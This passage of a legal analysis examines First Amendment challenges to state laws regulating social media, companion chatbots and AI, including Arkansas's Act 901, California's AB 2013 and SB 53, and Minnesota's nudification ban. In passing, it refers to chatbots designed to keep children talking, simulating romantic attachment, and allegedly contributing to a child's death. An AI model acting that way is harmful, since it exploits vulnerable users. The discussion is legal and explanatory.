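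The company would next have to meet Batchelder's requirement for evidence about the law's whole range of applications. A narrow definition of companion chatbots would make that easier because the company would have fewer kinds of service to examine. But it would also help the state if the court reached the question of tailoring, so it isn't obvious which side would benefit more.

If a court did reach the merits, Clay's reasoning would help the state, because his main point was that a parent's involvement reduces the harm of unsupervised use. But Ritz's objection seems stronger for chatbots than it was for social media, because chatbot conversations are private and a parent who consents once may never learn what later ones contain. A state could answer that objection by requiring continuing oversight, such as alerts when a child mentions suicide, but that would impose a heavier burden and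 raise privacy problems.

The outcome could change if the state also barred chatbots from discussing certain subjects with minors. Clay defended Ohio's law by arguing that it didn't restrict which ideas children could encounter, and he specifically declined to endorse using parental consent to censor information about history or medical services. His opinion supports state control over who opens an account much more than control over what the chatbot says.

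Neither set of rulings would bind a court in Connecticut, whose SB 5 includes chatbot provisions, because the state is in the Second Circuit. A judge there could follow whichever reasoning seemed more persuasive.

### Liability for harmful design

Some states have chosen to let families sue over harm rather than control who may open an account. Arkansas tried this with Act 901. According to MediaPost's *Arkansas Social Media Law Likely Violates First Amendment, Judge Rules*, the act prohibited algorithms and design features that could cause a user to die by suicide, buy drugs, develop an eating disorder or become addicted to social media. Parents could sue, as KTLO's *Judge temporarily blocks Arkansas Social Media Liability Law* (2025) reported, and each violation carried a $10,000 fine.

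Brooks wrote that the law's provisions "clearly impose content-based restrictions on speech", although the state described the law as regulating design. His view is understandable given the harms the law lists, because a feed usually leads someone to buy drugs or stop eating through the posts it contains. A platform worried about liability would therefore have to remove posts on those subjects. Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025) reports that he concluded the law covered too much protected speech compared with its legitimate uses. NetChoice had warned that vague rules and large fines would push platforms to remove discussions of everything from the Declaration of Independence to Taylor Swift's music.

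A different kind of design law has fared better in court. In August 2026, *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (Davila, 2026) denied requests to block California's limits on personalized feeds for minors, finding that TikTok, Meta and Google had not shown a likely First Amendment violation. Those limits apply regardless of what the posts are about, so a platform can comply without deciding which subjects are dangerous.

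The comparison suggests how a court might approach Minnesota's SF 4997, a bill on chatbot liability. If liability depends on chatbot statements that led a child to self-harm, NetChoice can raise much the same objections it made to Act 901, including that companies will avoid whole subjects to be safe. A developer might program its chatbot to end any conversation about depression, which could hurt the children who most need to talk. If liability depends instead on features such as a simulated romantic attachment or messages that urge a child to come back, the state can argue more plausibly that it is regulating a product rather than speech. Even then, the two are hard to separate, since a chatbot creates attachment largely through words.

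### Is the evidence of harm strong enough?

The evidence in the Ohio case was substantial but mixed. Batchelder cited a study of 6,595 American adolescents in which those who spent more than three hours a day on social media had double the risk of poor mental health outcomes. Researchers who compared students before and after Facebook reached their colleges found depression 9% and anxiety 12% above baseline. In a randomized trial, people who left a social media platform for four weeks felt better. But the trial's participants were adults and young adults, and most of the research was correlational. Another study in Ohio's evidence noted that meta-analyses had found small or negligible links between social media and well-being.

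It is probably easier to explain how a chatbot could have harmed a child than how social media could have. Chat logs can show what a system said to a particular child in the days before a death, as in Megan Garcia's lawsuit, while studies of social media often measure little more than hours of use. But a few such cases cannot show how common the harm is or how many lonely teenagers chatbots have helped. The research on those questions is newer and thinner than the research Ohio had on social media.

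Clay applied a fairly forgiving standard. He thought Ohio had enough evidence because the link between social media and children's well-being was "neither novel nor implausible". The claim that chatbots harm children is plausible, especially when a company designs them to keep users talking, but it is more novel, so a state might need more evidence. Clay also faulted NetChoice for offering no evidence that other media have the same effects. An AI company could try to offer such evidence by comparing chatbots with novels, games or social media, though the comparison with social media might not help it much.

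Another of Batchelder's points would help a state. She noted that social media companies' refusal to share data had made their products' effects harder to study, and she treated this as a reason not to hold gaps in the research against Ohio. Chatbot companies have the full text of their users' conversations, so a judge who agreed with her would have little sympathy for a developer that complained about missing research while keeping its logs private.

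## Disclosure duties and output bans in the first AI cases

A state can also require a company to disclose information about its service without regulating the service's design. NetChoice argues that such laws compel speech. The outcomes of its challenges are relevant to AI because several of the main state AI laws are disclosure laws. These laws regulate what the company itself says, so a court can rule on them without deciding whether a model's output is speech.

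### Reports and warnings in NetChoice's suits

California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, passed in 2022, regulates online services that children are likely to use. It required companies to report on the risks their products posed to children and how they would reduce them. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and held that this requirement was probably unconstitutional. It objected that companies would have to "opine on and mitigate the risk that children are exposed to harmful content", as Sokhansanj and Arnold recount in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (2026). To write such a report, a company must decide which content is harmful, and a state could use the report to press the company to remove lawful posts.

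The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Second Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) then imposed a wider injunction, but the Ninth Circuit overturned much of it in March 2026. Anyone who cites the design code as a law that failed under the First Amendment therefore needs to specify which part they mean, as the reporting duty shows most clearly.

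Warning laws can dictate the message as well as the subject. Colorado required social media platforms to show young users notices about the effects of social media, and a federal judge blocked the requirement in November 2025 in *NetChoice v. Weiser*. In 2026, NetChoice sued Minnesota, California and New York over their warning requirements.

### The tests for commercial speech

Courts usually don't apply strict scrutiny to compelled speech if it is commercial. The intermediate test for commercial speech comes from *Central Hudson* (1980), a Supreme Court case about an electric utility's advertising. Under that test, the state must have a substantial interest, and its law must directly advance that interest without being more extensive than necessary.

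*Zauderer* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, set an easier test for some disclosure requirements. A state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the duty is reasonably related to a substantial interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws survive this test, so a state's lawyers will usually argue that it applies.

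States have found it harder to defend disclosure requirements since 2018, when the Supreme Court struck down a California law on notices at crisis pregnancy centers, partly because abortion was a controversial topic. Lower courts disagree about how far that reasoning extends. Sokhansanj and Arnold contrast a 2019 Ninth Circuit decision upholding a notice about cell phone radiation with later decisions against cancer warnings for acrylamide and glyphosate. The judges in the cell phone case acknowledged a scientific dispute but did not consider it a heated political one. In the later cases, scientific disagreement was enough to make a warning controversial.

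That disagreement matters a great deal for AI because experts dispute many of its harms. Requiring a chatbot to tell users it is software should be fairly safe under *Zauderer*, but requiring it to tell them it can damage their mental health would raise much the same problem as Colorado's notices.

### California's training data law

The first major ruling on an AI disclosure law concerned California's AB 2013. Since January 1, 2026, the law has required developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of the data used to build those systems. The summary must address twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, when the developer collected the data, and whether they contain personal information or copyrighted material. Developers must also disclose whether they bought or licensed the data and whether they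 used synthetic data. The law covers both free and paid systems released since the start of 2022.

It is unclear how detailed a summary must be. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted fairly general disclosures without suing. The law has no penalties of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law.

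xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued at the end of December 2025. It argued that the law compelled speech, was too vague, and took its trade secrets without compensation. On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal denied a preliminary injunction. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces long passages from his order.

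Bernal first had to decide whether the summaries were commercial speech. The most threatening precedent was *X Corp. v. Bonta*, in which the Ninth Circuit in 2024 blocked a California law requiring social media companies to report on their content moderation. The reports had to address categories chosen by the state, such as hate speech, racism and misinformation. The court applied strict scrutiny because it considered the reports noncommercial.

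Bernal's reasoning puts AB 2013 on the other side of that line. He wrote that the law gives people information they can use to choose between AI models, and that there is "nothing political" about a consumer wanting to know whether a model's training included certain medical data. xAI replied that the law's real aim was to find biased data and so influence its models' outputs. But the language about bias that xAI cited came from the California Labor Federation, which supported the bill. Bernal found nothing in the law's text that required disclosures about bias or gave the state any power over outputs.

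He then chose *Central Hudson* over *Zauderer*. He said he might be inclined to find the disclosures factual and uncontroversial, but that the Supreme Court had rarely applied *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He recorded xAI as proposing *Zauderer*, though its complaint had argued for narrowing that test, so xAI may have offered it as a fallback. California therefore had to defend a modest disclosure law under a stricter test than states are used to.

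Bernal did not decide whether the law passes that test. He wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from a dataset summary, but that evidence might later show the summaries to be of little use, or the law to be broader than necessary. xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing", which is less than the likelihood of success that a preliminary injunction requires.

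At the next stage, general summaries like OpenAI's could make it hard for xAI to argue that compliance means giving away valuable secrets, and harder for California to show that the law does consumers much good. Demanding more detail would strengthen the state's argument that the law is useful but weaken its argument that the burden is small.

### The appeal

xAI has asked the Ninth Circuit to apply strict scrutiny. According to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), it argues that the only interest California asserted was "consumer curiosity", which Bernal had acknowledged is not generally enough. On this view he should have granted the injunction, not waited to see whether the state could find a better reason. The complaint has some force, because under heightened scrutiny the state has to justify its law.

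California answers that facts that help consumers choose between products are "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The state also says the summaries help people work out where a model's biases or limitations might come from, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). That is a sensible reason to want the information but a slightly risky argument, because Bernal relied on the fact that the law says nothing about bias.

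The appeals court heard argument on November 18, 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, Popular AI reports, citing Reuters. The question is difficult for the state because almost any fact about a company might help some customer. California could answer that its power does not extend to judgments or to details whose disclosure would do real commercial damage. That limit would be enough to save AB 2013 but could create problems for other laws. The court had not published a decision by November 28, and the law remained in effect.

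The Knight First Amendment Institute supports California, even though it is a free speech organization. In a brief described in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the institute argues that a few large companies control what the public can learn about systems that increasingly shape online life. It thinks courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that promote the flow of accurate information about commercial products, and that AB 2013 passes because it informs users without an apparent undue burden on xAI's speech. The argument relies on a traditional reason for protecting commercial speech, that it informs the audience. A law that gives the audience more accurate facts serves the same purpose.

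The institute's argument is persuasive for AB 2013, but it depends on the disclosed information being accurate and about a product. It would not obviously cover a law that requires a company to give its opinion on a social problem.

### What follows for safety plans

Most of the concern about the appeal is over its effect on other laws. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced AI models to publish safety frameworks and disclose how they assess and reduce risks, and New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports fears that a broad ruling for xAI could threaten both laws and Illinois's SB 315. Ben Rashkovich of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which filed a brief opposing xAI, nevertheless expects the courts to lean toward California.

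The effect on SB 53 would depend on the kind of duty at issue. The existing rulings give some guidance.

| What a company must disclose | Fact or judgment? | Closest guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of its training data | Fact | *xAI v. Bonta*: injunction denied, appeal pending |
| A policy it already follows | Fact about the company | *X Corp.*: judges suggested a state may require this |
| Its view of how its product exposes children to harm | Judgment | Design code: duty blocked |
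| A state's warning about health effects | The state's judgment | Colorado notices: blocked |

For a developer that had a safety framework before the law, the framework looks most like a policy the company already follows. A developer without one would have to write it and could object that the state was making it take positions. Still, the document would describe the developer's own procedures, and whether the developer follows them is a question of fact.

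Risk assessments are more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. A developer states facts when it reports which tests it ran and what its model scored, but if it must also say how likely the model is to help someone carry out a biological attack, it has to make a judgment on which experts disagree. In that case, NetChoice's win against the design code's report requirement would be a useful precedent for the developer.

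California could answer that the design code asked companies to judge other people's speech, which risked censorship, while SB 53 mainly concerns what a model might enable someone to do. That seems like a real difference. A weaker argument is that developers write their own assessments and may conclude that the risk is low, because companies would have written their own design code reports too.

Bernal's reason for treating AB 2013's disclosures as commercial speech also fits SB 53 less well. Someone choosing a chatbot may care what data went into it, but is unlikely to choose one for its developer's plans to prevent a biological attack. Most of the people those plans protect are not customers. A court could therefore accept Bernal's reasoning and still find that parts of SB 53 regulate noncommercial speech. Those parts could survive strict scrutiny, since preventing mass deaths is about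 as compelling as a state interest can be, but California would have to show that it could not achieve the same thing with less compelled speech.

One advantage of SB 53 over AB 2013 is that it lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, as Sokhansanj points out. This should help with the takings claim and perhaps also with tailoring. For future laws, Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments, tie disclosures to the product, and avoid making companies adopt the government's framing of contested issues. Following that advice would make a law safer in court, but it could make the disclosures less informative, because a regulator worried about catastrophic risk wants to know what the developer thinks its test results mean.

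### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

Some AI laws go further and prohibit certain outputs. Minnesota's HF 1606, enacted in May 2026 with one vote against, bars companies from letting users generate realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part that the original photo did not show. The state can seek up to $500,000 each time a company allows it, and victims can sue for damages.

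xAI sued on July 27 and moved for an injunction two days later, three days before the law took effect. It called the law an overbroad, content-based ban on speech. According to TechSpot, it argued that the ban could cover harmless pictures of shirtless men or people in swimwear, and that a company whose users made 100,000 prohibited images could owe $50 billion. The US Justice Department filed in support of xAI, as Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*.

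Judge Donovan Frank denied a preliminary injunction on September 4, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law's enactment. He wrote that a company that truly feared irreparable harm "would have acted more quickly" (quoted in Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). He also thought the balance of harms favored the state, and noted that xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing nonconsensual images. But he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, so his decision is weak evidence that a ban like Minnesota's is constitutional.

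Frank had recent authority for taking delay seriously. In February 2026, the Eighth Circuit let Minnesota keep enforcing a separate law on election deepfakes because a state legislator had waited 16 months to seek an injunction (Bloomberg Law, *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit*, 2026). Frank stood by his reasoning when xAI asked him to suspend the nudification ban during its appeal (Miller, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*, 2026).

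The Eighth Circuit disagreed with him about the outcome and on October 2 blocked enforcement while the appeal continues (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). The order was a single sentence with no reasons (Bot Mutiny, *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals*, 2026). The judges may have doubted the law's constitutionality or thought three months a much shorter delay than 16. A company can cite the order to show that an appeals court has blocked a state AI law, but not for any principle about AI and speech.

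Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, focuses on the law's strict liability, under which a company can be liable even if it did not know about the image and was not careless. He thinks the Eighth Circuit may settle in this appeal what state of mind the First Amendment requires before a state can punish an AI company.

In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court reversed a bookseller's conviction for having an obscene book in his shop because the law did not require proof that he knew its contents. The Court reasoned that under such a law, booksellers would sell only books they had inspected, and the public would lose access to lawful books. An AI company facing a $500,000 fine per image has a similar incentive to block anything that resembles nudity, including medical illustrations and beach photos.

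The comparison to a bookseller is imperfect because xAI's own system makes the image, and xAI can test and adjust its filters before releasing the system. Requiring that the company knew of a particular image might also make the law nearly useless, because the software generates images without any employee seeing them. Minnesota could avoid much of the problem by punishing only companies that ignore an obvious risk or fail to take reasonable precautions. Companies would still have a strong reason to prevent nudification, but they wouldn't be penalized every time a reasonable filter failed.

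### Montana's election deepfake law

A federal judge in Montana reached the First Amendment question in a case about AI-altered images. A political committee called Accountability in State Government had used AI to add pride flags and preferred pronouns to photos of candidates in its flyers. Three candidates filed complaints under Montana's 2025 deepfake law, and the state's Commissioner of Political Practices wrote to the committee's treasurer that he was investigating. The committee sued a week later, on May 6, 2026.

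The judge granted a preliminary injunction on September 16. According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, the judge applied strict scrutiny because the law restricted speech based on both its content and its viewpoint. The judge found that protecting elections was a compelling interest but that the law was not narrowly tailored to it. The commissioner's statement that he would dismiss the complaints did not end the case.

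The judge also treated the other requirements for an injunction differently from Frank, finding that irreparable harm and the public interest favored the challengers once there was a serious First Amendment question. Frank started with harm and never reached the constitutional question. A challenger that sues promptly after a specific threat, as the Montana committee did, has a much better chance of getting a court to consider its free speech claim.

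The injunction protects only the committee and its treasurer, because the judge read the Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *Trump v. CASA* as limiting relief to the plaintiffs. Montana can still enforce the law against everyone else, including AI companies.

The ruling may also help AI companies less than it helps their users. The committee was a human speaker that used AI to alter photos for a political message. Political speech has some of the strongest First Amendment protection, and courts have long protected exaggerated or unflattering pictures of politicians. A developer sued over a fake nude of a private person would be defending an image that has much less public value and does much more direct harm to the person in it.
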